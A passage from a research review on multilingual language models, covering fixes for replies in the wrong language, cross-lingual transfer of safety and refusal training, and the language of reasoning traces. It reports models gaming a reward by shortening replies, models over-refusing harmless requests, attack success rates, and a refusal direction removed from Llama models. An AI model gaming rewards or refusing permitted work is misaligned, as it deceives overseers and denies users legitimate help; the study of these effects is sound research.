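| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

When English is allowed, SFT fixes the language about as well as TLPO but lowers accuracy by 7.6 points, compared with 0.3 for TLPO. Most of that drop may come from the training answers rather than the language training itself, because SFT used answers from an existing dataset, while the other methods used replies that each model had generated. SFT's low score when English is penalised is also weak evidence against it. Its accuracy figures are identical in both settings, which suggests that the researchers used the same SFT models for both. They also discarded prompts that contained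 characters from outside the target language but do not report screening the answers in the same way.

ORPO had a much smaller effect here than in the Korean experiments. Lee and colleagues used replies written entirely in English as the rejected examples, while each pair in this comparison consisted of two of the model's own replies, one with a slip and one without. Two such replies can differ in hundreds of words that have nothing to do with the slip, which makes it harder for the model to learn that language is the relevant difference.

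TLPO also has drawbacks that the averages don't show. With Llama 3.1 8B, TLPO and DPO had the same accuracy averaged over the four languages, 55.95%, and TLPO's pass rate was only slightly higher. In Arabic, TLPO raised the model's pass rate from 93.5% to 99.5% but lowered its score on mathematics problems answered in Arabic from 74.9% to 65.2%. DPO raised the pass rate to 98.4%, and the mathematics score fell only to 73.0%. DPO would have been the better choice for an Arabic speaker who wants help with mathematics.

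Suppressing English altogether lowered accuracy for every method. A model that avoids every English word cannot use the English abbreviations and technical terms that speakers of the reply language use.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on whole replies, with a reward of +1 for a reply without language confusion and −1 for a reply with it. Replies from Llama and Ministral soon became much shorter, and Gemma's shrank to about three quarters of their original length. Only Qwen's replies stayed stable in length. A shorter reply has fewer places where the wrong language can appear, so the models could earn the reward without getting better at keeping to the right language.

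When TLPO lowered the probability of a few wrong-language tokens, other wrong-language tokens that the training had not targeted also became less likely. The researchers conjecture that tokens of one language depend on shared components inside the model, so training against some of them makes the others less likely too. This may explain how a model can generalise from so little data.

### Examples in the prompt

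Developers can also correct the reply language without training, by putting worked examples in the prompt. Marchisio and colleagues machine-translated five English questions with their answers and placed them before the actual question. The examples were never in the language the reply should use, so the model couldn't simply copy the language from them.

With five examples, Command R Base passed on 99.0% of same-language prompts and 95.0% of cross-language ones, with hardly any stray words. Both line-level scores are higher than those of any fine-tuned version. Most of the improvement came from the examples, since a question-and-answer layout without them scored only 85.3% and 20.9%. A single example raised the averages to 94.1% and 90.7%, but the results were less reliable, and French scored only 47.5% on same-language prompts.

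Examples in the prompt had a mixed effect on the finished Command R, which had already been through Cohere's alignment training. One example raised its cross-language pass rate from 68.1% to 82.9% but cut its same-language rate from 98.6% to 68.3%. On English prompts the rate fell from 99.5% to 5.5%, apparently because the model replied in the language of the example instead of the language of the question. A developer who adds a foreign-language example to every prompt could therefore cause more replies in the wrong language.

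Worked examples don't change the model's weights, so they can't erode its abilities as fine-tuning can. But they take up room in every prompt, and five questions and answers don't replace the rest of alignment training, including refusals. Their success with the base model is most useful as evidence about why models reply in the wrong language. Command R Base could already write in the right language almost every time if the prompt made the task clear, so fine-tuning did not have to teach it any new language skill.

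### How much English training explains

The evidence that English-only training causes wrong-language replies is strong for Command R Base, because Marchisio and colleagues varied little besides the language of the data. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, that cause is an inference from the pattern of scores. Their collapse was also far larger than any drop English SFT caused in Command R Base, so something else probably contributed.

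English-only training doesn't always make a model reply in English to instructions in other languages. Shaham and colleagues fine-tuned 12 copies of PaLM 2-S, each in a single language, and found on reading the replies that every copy consistently answered in the language of the instruction. They suggest that this was because PaLM 2's pretraining was highly multilingual, unlike that of the more English-centric Llama models. The small amount of fine-tuning may also have helped, since 4,640 examples give a model less opportunity to acquire a bias. They report no error rate, so they could have missed occasional replies in the wrong language.

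The same English training could look disastrous in one model and harmless in another, depending on how often each model replied in the correct language beforehand. In Arabic, English SFT lowered Command R Base's rate of correct-language replies from 94.9% to 54.1%. If the language of each reply is treated as a single choice, this cuts the odds of a correct choice by a factor of about 16. The same cut would lower a model that started at 99.9% to 98.4%, and someone reading its replies might notice nothing wrong.

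A direct test of this explanation would have to vary the pretraining mix while holding the fine-tuning fixed, and none of these experiments did. They also don't cover the largest current assistants, whose developers rarely disclose the languages of their alignment data.

Neither hypothesis about transfer fully explains the results. English SFT harmed performance in Arabic and Turkish, although its training data included neither language, and fine-tuning in six languages improved performance in six others. Both findings would be expected if all languages share a rule for choosing the reply language. But the same English SFT slightly improved performance in Vietnamese, so any shared rule would have to be much more firmly established in some languages than in others.

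## Training experiments on safety transfer

Two experiments from 2024 had nearly opposite results on whether safety training in English carries over to other languages. In the first, the training made six models much less likely to write toxic text in 17 languages. In the second, the training halved one measure of harmful answers in English but lowered it by no more than eight points in any of nine other languages.

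### English training against toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, worked with base models, which only continue a text. Their training data had 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation. They used DPO, which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For a preferred continuation $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ of prompt $x$, the loss is

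$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the frozen copy, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to that copy. Both fractions start at 1. If training doubles the probability of the harmless continuation and halves that of the toxic one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63 (with $\beta = 0.1$).

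Li and colleagues tested the models on about 1,000 prompts likely to draw toxic text. Each model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for every prompt, and Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated them. The table gives the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the 17 languages.

| Model | Share of parameters trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | all | 46.8 | 3.9 |
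| BLOOM 1.7B | all | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | under 2% | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | under 2% | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | under 2% | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 8B | under 2% | 56.8 | 23.2 |

These percentages are high partly because a prompt counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If the continuations were independent, mGPT's 46.8% before training would correspond to about 2.5% of continuations being toxic, and its 3.9% after training to about 0.16%.

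The training made the text from all six models less fluent, as estimated by another model, and the text from the four larger ones except BLOOM also became less varied. BLOOM 7.1B's scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed in the four languages that Li and colleagues checked.

### Neurons that respond in many languages

To explain the result, Li and colleagues examined the internal computations of mGPT. Each layer of such a model takes in a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds to it. A neuron in the layer becomes active when the vector matches a certain pattern. It then adds its own vector to the stream, which makes some words more likely to come next.

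Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments from the model's internal state. They picked the 100 neurons whose added vectors most resembled what the classifier had learned, and kept the 36 that were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Several of these made related words more likely in many languages. One promoted words for sex in English, Spanish, Italian and Russian.

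Turning down these 36 neurons, out of 196,608, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 without any training. Turning up four of them made the model continue "I want to" with obscenities in Chinese, French and Spanish. After the English DPO training, the 36 neurons were less active in every language. This doesn't prove that the neurons account for the whole effect of DPO, and mGPT is a small model, but it shows how English examples could change what a model writes in Korean. Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples in one language can also weaken its safety in others.

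Transfer was weakest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues could partly predict this with a sentence-retrieval test, which uses the model's internal state for a sentence in one language to find the English sentence with the same meaning. Across the 17 languages, retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity.

A neuron responds to the model's internal state, so it should respond similarly to a Spanish sentence and its English translation if their states are similar. If the Hindi translation produces a very different state, English training has less effect on it. But the four weakest languages also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining, and most of the strongest are close relatives of English or share much of its vocabulary. With only 17 languages, these influences are hard to separate.

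### Refusal training on Llama 2

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained the base version of Llama 2 7B to respond safely to harmful requests. They machine-translated an English human preference dataset into nine other languages and compared training in one language with training in all ten. Some versions had only supervised fine-tuning, while others then had reinforcement learning with a separate scoring model. They classified English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French as high-resource, and Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu as low-resource, following a list from the NLLB translation project.

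GPT-4 then classified the replies to harmful requests as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of replies that were harmful, excluding the irrelevant ones.

| Training | English | Other high-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 75.3 | 80.4 |
| SFT, English | 43 | 71.3 | 79.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, English | 60 | 70.3 | 79.2 |
| SFT, Kamba | 79 | 73.8 | 81.0 |
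| SFT, ten languages | 52 | 58.8 | 70.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, ten languages | 63 | 66.8 | 78.0 |
| Meta's released chat model | 30 | 37.0 | 57.0 |

English SFT helped mostly in English. The rate fell by 43 points in English but by an average of only 4 points in the other high-resource languages, and in French it rose from 70% to 76%. Training in ten languages helped more widely, though the rate fell about half as much in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

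Reinforcement learning did worse than SFT when training used all ten languages, probably because of its scoring model. That model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is about chance, so training on its scores can't teach a model much in those languages.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the underlying problem is a lack of text in low-resource languages during pretraining. This fits their finding that SFT on Kamba examples didn't lower the harmful rate even in Kamba. They also repeated the ten-language SFT on a version of Llama 2 with further multilingual pretraining. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups of languages, so the extra text helped a little but did not narrow the gap between them.

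### Why the two results differ

Model size and pretraining data can't explain the whole disagreement, because both teams trained Llama 2 7B. English training cut the model's toxicity rate from 55.5% to 21.4% across 17 languages in the toxicity experiment, but barely helped in Spanish or Chinese in the refusal experiment.

The tasks may account for much of the difference in results. A model can write less toxic text just by making certain words less likely, but to refuse a request it has to recognise what the user wants and write a different kind of reply. But the teams also used different data and training methods. DPO, for example, penalises the toxic continuation directly, while SFT does not. Shen and colleagues' training was also not very effective even in English.

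English SFT halved Llama 2's harmful rate in English, mostly because refusals replaced irrelevant replies, those that ignored the request. Shen and colleagues exclude irrelevant replies when they calculate the harmful rate. These fell from 74% of all English replies to 55% after the SFT, while harmless replies rose from 4% to 26% and harmful ones fell only from 22% to 19%. In the low-resource languages, about 20% of all replies were harmful both before and after the ten-language SFT.

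Neither experiment shows much about the effect of model size. The smallest models in the toxicity experiment improved most, but Li and colleagues trained all the parameters in those models and less than 2% of the parameters in the larger ones. They didn't test low-resource languages because Perspective API doesn't support them, so their result doesn't conflict with the failures in Hausa and Igbo.

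More recent work supports the idea that a model's grasp of a language limits safety transfer to it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests in English, Chinese and Korean from a model's internal state, then tested it in Swahili on Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. The classifier did better on models that scored higher on general knowledge in Swahili, although the gains levelled off. A curve fitted to these results matched them almost perfectly, but it had three adjustable parameters and covered only one model series.

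The same study shows that transfer can be uneven even when the training itself works well. After SFT in English, Chinese and Korean, the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 17% to 2% in Thai but only from 46% to 38% in Swahili. Neither language was in the training data.

### Safety training in six languages

Most multilingual training sets are translations from English. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) instead paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 900 harmful prompts in each language. The writers marked each prompt as "global" if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or "local" if it depended on a particular culture or history. One local prompt in Filipino asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, shouldn't receive an education.

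The researchers used a language model to expand 100 of the prompts in each language into a total of 5,457 safety examples. They combined these with 30,000 general examples to train a version of Aya 23 8B, Cohere's multilingual assistant, in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. Harmful replies fell by 56.6% after SFT and by 54.7% when DPO followed SFT. The DPO version's answers to ordinary prompts also beat the original model's 71% of the time, so the safety training did not make it less helpful overall, though it became somewhat worse at translation.

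The model trained with DPO without prior SFT was less safe than the one trained with SFT and then DPO, and its answers to ordinary prompts beat the original model's only 48% of the time.

Harmful replies fell in all six languages, including by 79.0% in Arabic, 72.4% in Hindi and 32.1% in French. Training can therefore help several languages at once, but because all six were in the training data, the experiment doesn't show how much examples in one language help another.

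The experiment tested transfer between kinds of harm. After SFT and DPO with only local examples, harmful replies to global prompts fell by 77.8%, compared with 66.2% after training with only global examples. Aakanksha and colleagues don't know why the local examples worked better, but the result suggests that a model can learn something general about harm from examples tied to particular places.

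GPT-4 labeled the replies to these harmful prompts for harm, but a human check of the same replies found many more of them harmful. People rated 56.7% of the original model's replies harmful, while GPT-4 rated 30.8% harmful. After SFT and DPO, the rates fell to 30.5% by human ratings and 14.4% by GPT-4's, a similar relative improvement.

### English compared with up to twelve languages

A European dataset, RefusEU, allows a more direct comparison of language mixes. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* used language models to generate harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to reject. It started with versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction had already been removed, so they answered most harmful requests. It then used DPO to restore refusals with different mixes of languages.

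The table gives attack success rates in percent. The "lower-resource" group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
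| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The researchers conclude that English training alone is not enough. Results from the larger model support this. English training left rates of 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, while training in all 12 languages lowered them to 1.5% and 0.7%. But the English set had one-twelfth as many examples, which may explain part of the difference.

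For the smaller model, training in English gave a lower average rate than training in all 12 languages together. It also made the model reply in the wrong language much more often in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Some of the apparent safety in those languages may therefore have come from a general shift towards English.

These results show that refusals can transfer from English as strongly as the avoidance of toxic text did. However, the models had been through Meta's safety training before someone removed the refusal direction. A few thousand English examples may have restored the earlier behavior in all the languages, which would be easier than training a base model to refuse.

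The team also trained the 8B model separately in each of the 12 languages, using training sets of the same size. The average attack success rate across all 12 test languages was 2.5% after English training, 3.5% after French, 15.1% after Lithuanian and 20.8% after Latvian. After Latvian training, the rate on English requests was still 35%. Training in Czech worked nearly as well on Polish requests (3.9%) as training in Polish (3.4%), so training in a related language can sometimes replace training in the target language. But training in Portuguese left the rate in Slovak at 23.7%, which suggests that training in a single well-resourced language is not always enough.

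None of the mixes had much effect on general knowledge. The average score on a multilingual test stayed within about a third of a percentage point of each starting model's score, and scores also changed little in Chinese and Korean, which were not in the training data.

### Over-refusal

Every preferred answer in RefusEU is a refusal, so the training may also have made the models refuse harmless requests more often. A multiple-choice knowledge test might not reveal this.

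The training set in *How I Aligned Your Model* includes harmless requests for this reason. The researchers remove the harmful words from an English request, translate the remaining template, and fill the gaps with either harmful or harmless words. This lets them produce harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same wording in each of 44 languages. They report that training on this data made models more resistant to attacks and reduced over-refusal.

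Refusal rates on the harmless versions also change the interpretation of some earlier results. Version 1.5 of the small Apertus model answered fewer harmful requests than the first version, but it also refused 29.6% of harmless ones, up from 12.2%. Part of the apparent safety transfer from English was therefore probably a general increase in refusals. The gpt-oss model answered almost none of the harmful requests but refused 45.1% of the harmless ones. Gemma 4 31B answered slightly more harmful requests and refused 7.5% of the harmless ones.

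These over-refusal rates may be overestimates. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the researchers' "harmless" labels, and they often disagreed because the softened request still sounded dangerous.

### Using a model's English behaviour as the standard

If a model already refuses reliably in English, its English behavior can be used to train it in other languages. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one by subtracting the unsafe answer's average log-probability per token from the safe answer's. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gap was 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali, which means the safe answer's tokens were typically about five times as probable as the unsafe answer's in English but only 4% more probable in Bengali. The attack success rate on the same requests was 9% in English and 55% in Bengali.

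Their method trains the model to bring the gap in each other language, $G_t$, closer to the original gap in English, $G_{\text{en}}$:

$$L = (\beta G_t - G_{\text{en}})^2 + \lVert h_{\text{en}} - h_{\text{en}}^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2.$$

Here $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The second term limits how much the model changes in English by comparing its internal state on English text, $h_{\text{en}}$, with its state before training. Training on 100 examples in each of seven languages lowered the average attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 6.0%. With the same data, SFT lowered it to 22.3% and DPO to 14.7%. General knowledge scores fell slightly, while mathematics scores outside English rose.

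The results depended heavily on the reference language. With Bengali as the reference, the attack success rate rose to 58.2%, nearly twice as high as before training, and with Swahili it rose to 44.5%. This makes sense because the gap between safe and unsafe answers is close to zero in those languages, so the training teaches the model to be almost indifferent between them. The method can therefore transfer only as much safety as the model already has in the reference language.

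*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* presents a training method that needs no example answers. Two copies of the same model receive a harmful request in a language such as Bengali. One copy, the teacher, also sees the request in English, along with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training then moves the other copy's word probabilities towards the teacher's, with extra weight on the words that matter most for refusing.

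The training used requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the tests covered ten languages. With the new method, Llama 3 8B's average attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered it only to 50.8%. General knowledge scores stayed the same after the new method but fell from 48.2% to 17.7% after SFT. Guessing would score about 25% on a test with four possible answers, so the SFT version had probably stopped answering many questions properly.

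Yang and colleagues train a small classifier to detect harm from the model's internal state at the layer where sentences group by meaning more than by language. They then train the model to use the classifier's output when it replies. Training this way on data only in English, Chinese and Korean cut the attack success rate against Qwen 2.5 7B in Swahili from 56% to 13%, while standard methods left it between 44% and 57%. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) and *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also train components that several languages share. However, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the model's English safety representations.

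Each team's method came first in its own comparison, but the ranking of the other methods varied between comparisons. Zhao and colleagues' method easily beat KTO, a common form of preference tuning, in their own tests on Llama 3.1 8B (6.0% against 18.6%), but did slightly worse than KTO in Yang and colleagues' tests on the same model (5.3% against 3.4%). The two teams trained on different languages and different amounts of data, which may matter as much as the choice of method.

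The number of languages that safety training needs depends on the model and the method. With SFT, three were enough for Thai but not for Swahili, while four were enough for Swahili when Llama 3 learned from its own English behaviour. Adding examples does not reliably make up for the lack of a good reference. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, every method benefited less as more data was added, and some of the standard methods eventually got worse.

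Developers can also avoid some of this training by translating each request into English before the model handles it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes this strategy as widely used. In the RefusEU experiments, translating ordinary requests into English and the replies back made the 8B models' text more fluent and correct in the lower-resource languages, but helped the 70B models little.

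Safety training alone won't make a model useful in a language it can't write. After learning from its own English behaviour, Qwen 3 8B still had an attack success rate of 63.8% in Swahili, but that figure includes unusable replies, which the researchers counted as failures. Unusable replies accounted for 57.1 percentage points and unsafe replies for only 6.7. The model reasoned safely in English about the Swahili requests but then failed to write a valid answer in Swahili.

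## The language in which reasoning models think

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words. The model may answer a Swahili question in Swahili while its trace is in English or switches between English and Chinese. Checking final answers for language confusion would not detect this.

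*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah, 2026) reports that open reasoning models write their traces overwhelmingly in English, whatever the language of the question. In *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, Bajpai (2025) tested two small models and found that they often switched to English partway through a trace, even when the prompt was entirely in another language.

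### Rewards for the answer alone

Reinforcement learning can leave the language of the trace entirely open. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a first version of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, directly from a base model. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, and a program gave credit for a correct answer and for putting the trace between the right markers, regardless of the trace's language.

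The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response with the others in its group. If response $i$ has reward $r_i$, the push towards or away from it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose all 16 responses to a Chinese question have the right format and four are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training weights each correct response by +1.73 and each wrong one by −0.58. A correct trace that mixes Chinese and English gets the same +1.73 as one entirely in Chinese. If mixed traces reach the right answer slightly more often, training will make mixing more common.

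R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suggests this happened because the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages.

For the next version, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language:

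$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}.$$

A 1,000-word trace with 950 words in the target language therefore earns 0.95, on top of the other rewards. In DeepSeek's comparison, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable traces. But the model was optimised for Chinese and English, and DeepSeek warns that it may still reason, and even reply, in English when the question is in another language.

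### Mixing Chinese and English

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) counted language switches in responses to 500 mathematics problems, ignoring formulas. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, switched language at least once on 77.4% of the problems when they were in Chinese, but on only 0.6% when they were in English. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant from the same family, switched on 8.8% of the Chinese problems.

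This fits the idea that rewarding only correct answers encourages mixing, but the DeepSeek models fit it less well. R1-Zero switched on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, even though R1 had the language reward. Li and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from DeepSeek's account because they always took the most probable next token. They also tracked a smaller model through reinforcement learning and found that switching increased as training went on. The mixed responses scored better than single-language ones in the same group, which would lead GRPO to favour them.

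To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues blocked English words in QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Blocking words may itself lower accuracy by ruling out the model's most natural continuation, but the examination result shows that this effect does not always outweigh the benefit.

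Some switches have an obvious use. The English word "undefined" takes one token and has a precise mathematical meaning, while the Chinese alternatives take two tokens and are more ambiguous. Other switches seem to be a sign that the model is struggling. On hard problems, it sometimes changed to English altogether and often still failed.

Li and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether a switch would help, and used it to block or force switches. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on the first set of problems and 2.9 on the examination questions, although the gains varied widely between test splits. These results support the claim that some switches help and that the model does not reliably choose the helpful ones, which is weaker than the researchers' claim that mixing is a deliberate strategy.

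### English reasoning about other languages

A small amount of English training can change the language a model reasons in, whatever the language of the question. Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, studied versions of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on 1,000 English problems with long reasoning traces. Before this fine-tuning, the models answered mathematics questions in the language of the question, but afterwards they reasoned and answered mostly in English.

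In the four languages that the researchers examined closely, at least 92.5% of the sentences in the traces were entirely in English. Most of the rest quoted a phrase from the question as part of working out its meaning in English. For instance, the trace for a Japanese problem about the fibre needed for a robe included the Japanese words for "half of that" in a question about what "that" referred to.

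The reasoning skill itself transferred well. On MGSM, a set of 250 primary-school mathematics problems in 11 languages, the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 81.0%, while the original assistant averaged 74.1% with worked examples in its prompt. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 57.2%.

Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues also varied the languages of the question and the trace separately. These are the 14-billion-parameter model's scores for English and Swahili, in percent.

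| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 94.4 | 84.0 |
| Question in Swahili | 59.6 | 44.4 |

Changing the question from English to Swahili lowered scores by 35 points when the reasoning stayed in English, while changing the reasoning to Swahili lowered them by 10 when the question stayed in English. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from misreading the question rather than from the choice of reasoning language. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) cites other studies that trace much of the gap between languages to the same cause.

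More English training does not always improve a model's performance in other languages. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 English and Chinese examples scored 14.4% in Telugu, while the much smaller model trained on 1,000 English examples scored 58.0%. Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues think the heavier training made the larger model lose some of its ability in low-resource languages.

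### Making a model reason in the user's language

*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models in 11 languages. In the first condition, the researchers asked each model to think in a particular language. In the second, they also started the model's trace with "By request, I will start thinking in [language]", translated into that language. The table gives results for five of the models on AIME problems, in percent.

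| Model | Trace in requested language, asked | Same, trace begun for it | Accuracy, asked | Same, trace begun for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 48.5 | 90.7 | 17.4 | 8.3 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 40.9 | 95.9 | 27.2 | 14.4 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 27.6 | 84.1 | 31.2 | 17.2 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |

Asking a model to think in a particular language often failed. When asked to think in French, R1-Distill 32B almost always wrote in English, and when asked to think in Japanese, it usually wrote in Chinese. Starting the model's trace in the requested language nearly always worked but lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points. On the easier MGSM problems, the 32B model scored 70.2% without this intervention and 71.7% with it.

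The loss of accuracy also depends on the language. When Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues made their 32-billion-parameter model reason in the language of each MGSM question, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.5% in high-resource languages and from 80.8% to 73.4% in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

The length of the reasoning may explain part of this. Reasoning in Swahili took about 3.5 times as much computation as reasoning in French, probably because the models split Swahili words into more tokens. Qi and colleagues stopped every response at about 16,000 tokens, so some traces may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

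But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models also make better use of English text with the same meaning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gave models reasoning traces from other languages. Swahili and Telugu traces usually led to more correct answers when first translated into English.

Qi and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 translated examples in Thai or Telugu. The model then reasoned in the requested language nearly every time, but its accuracy still fell. Training on 250 examples recovered little of the lost accuracy.

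### Whether the cost has shrunk

Experiments from 2026 found a much smaller drop in performance when models had enough training in reasoning in the language. Lasbordes and colleagues translated about 500,000 English examples into each of five languages and trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base for each. Both versions were trained on the same questions and answers in, say, French, but one had French reasoning traces and the other English ones. Another model, trained only on English, served as a reference. The table shows average scores in percent on tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding.

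| Language of the test | Traces in that language | English traces | Trained only on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 75.0 | 74.3 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.7 | 73.5 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.3 | 74.4 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 73.9 | 66.5 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 70.5 | 38.0 |

Reasoning in the user's language lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.5 points on average. The drop was larger on AIME problems, at 5 to 8 points in the first four languages and 12 in Swahili. On primary-school mathematics in Swahili, however, the version with Swahili traces scored higher, at 93.2% versus 89.7%.

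The Swahili results also support the view that comprehension is the main problem. Training on Swahili questions and answers raised the score from 38.0% to 70.5%, even though the reasoning traces stayed in English. The choice of reasoning language made little difference by comparison.

Lasbordes and colleagues then copied the middle layers of the English model into the other models, without further training. This closed most of the remaining gap in French and German and 60% of it in Swahili, and the traces stayed in the target language. Much of a model's reasoning skill therefore seems not to depend on the language of its trace.

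Reinforcement learning gives similar results. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters and compared two bonuses for correct answers, one for reasoning in English and one for reasoning in the language of the question. Models rewarded for reasoning in English scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model, with larger differences in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. These averages leave out the hardest cases, because the researchers could reward reasoning in a language only if the model already used it at least 2.5% of the time.

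In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues at Cohere (2026) trained a small model (3.35 billion parameters) to reason in 45 languages and compared it with a second model trained on the same data with English reasoning traces. The multilingual model reasoned in the language of the question more than 93% of the time on each of six benchmarks, and scored at most 2 to 3 points lower than the second model on five of them. On hard mathematics in languages other than English, it scored 11.1%, while the second model scored 18.6%.

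Models trained to reason in many languages now lose less accuracy when they reason in the user's language, but newer models don't seem to lose any less than older ones when forced to do so. When Mofakhami and colleagues started Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning trace in the user's language, its score on hard mathematics fell by about 12 points, similar to the losses in 2025. All three training studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how large the loss would be in the biggest current assistants.

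These experiments also bear on whether models learn general rules or habits tied to particular languages. Training a model to reason in Spanish on Spanish questions fits both "reason in Spanish" and "reason in the language of the question". Dobler and colleagues found that models trained in one language, when given questions in a new one, produced 51% of their reasoning traces in the training language, 35% in the question's language and 9% in English. Models trained in 11 languages consistently reasoned in the question's language, even when it was absent from the training. Mofakhami and colleagues likewise found that adding more languages made their models more likely to reason in the user's language when they had no reasoning examples in it. Similarly, examples in a few languages were enough to teach models a rule about reply language that covered others.

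### Accuracy or a readable trace

The argument for leaving the trace in English, or in a mix of languages, is that the model uses it to work out the answer. A Telugu trace that makes the answer worse doesn't help a user who wants a hard problem solved correctly, and the user also pays for the extra tokens. Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues therefore recommend letting models trained mainly on English reasoning keep to high-resource languages.

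Others argue that people need to be able to check how a model reached its answer. Mofakhami and colleagues point out that an English trace excludes everyone who doesn't read English, which matters most in fields such as healthcare. And if many errors begin with a misread question, a Swahili speaker is well placed to spot the misreading, but only in a trace they can read.

The conflict is sharper for moral questions, because a program often can't verify the answers. *MET* (2026) argues that models should reason about moral questions in the user's language, because people can check a trace only if they understand it. In its experiments, forcing Qwen3-4B to do this without further training lowered performance by an average of 2.17 points.

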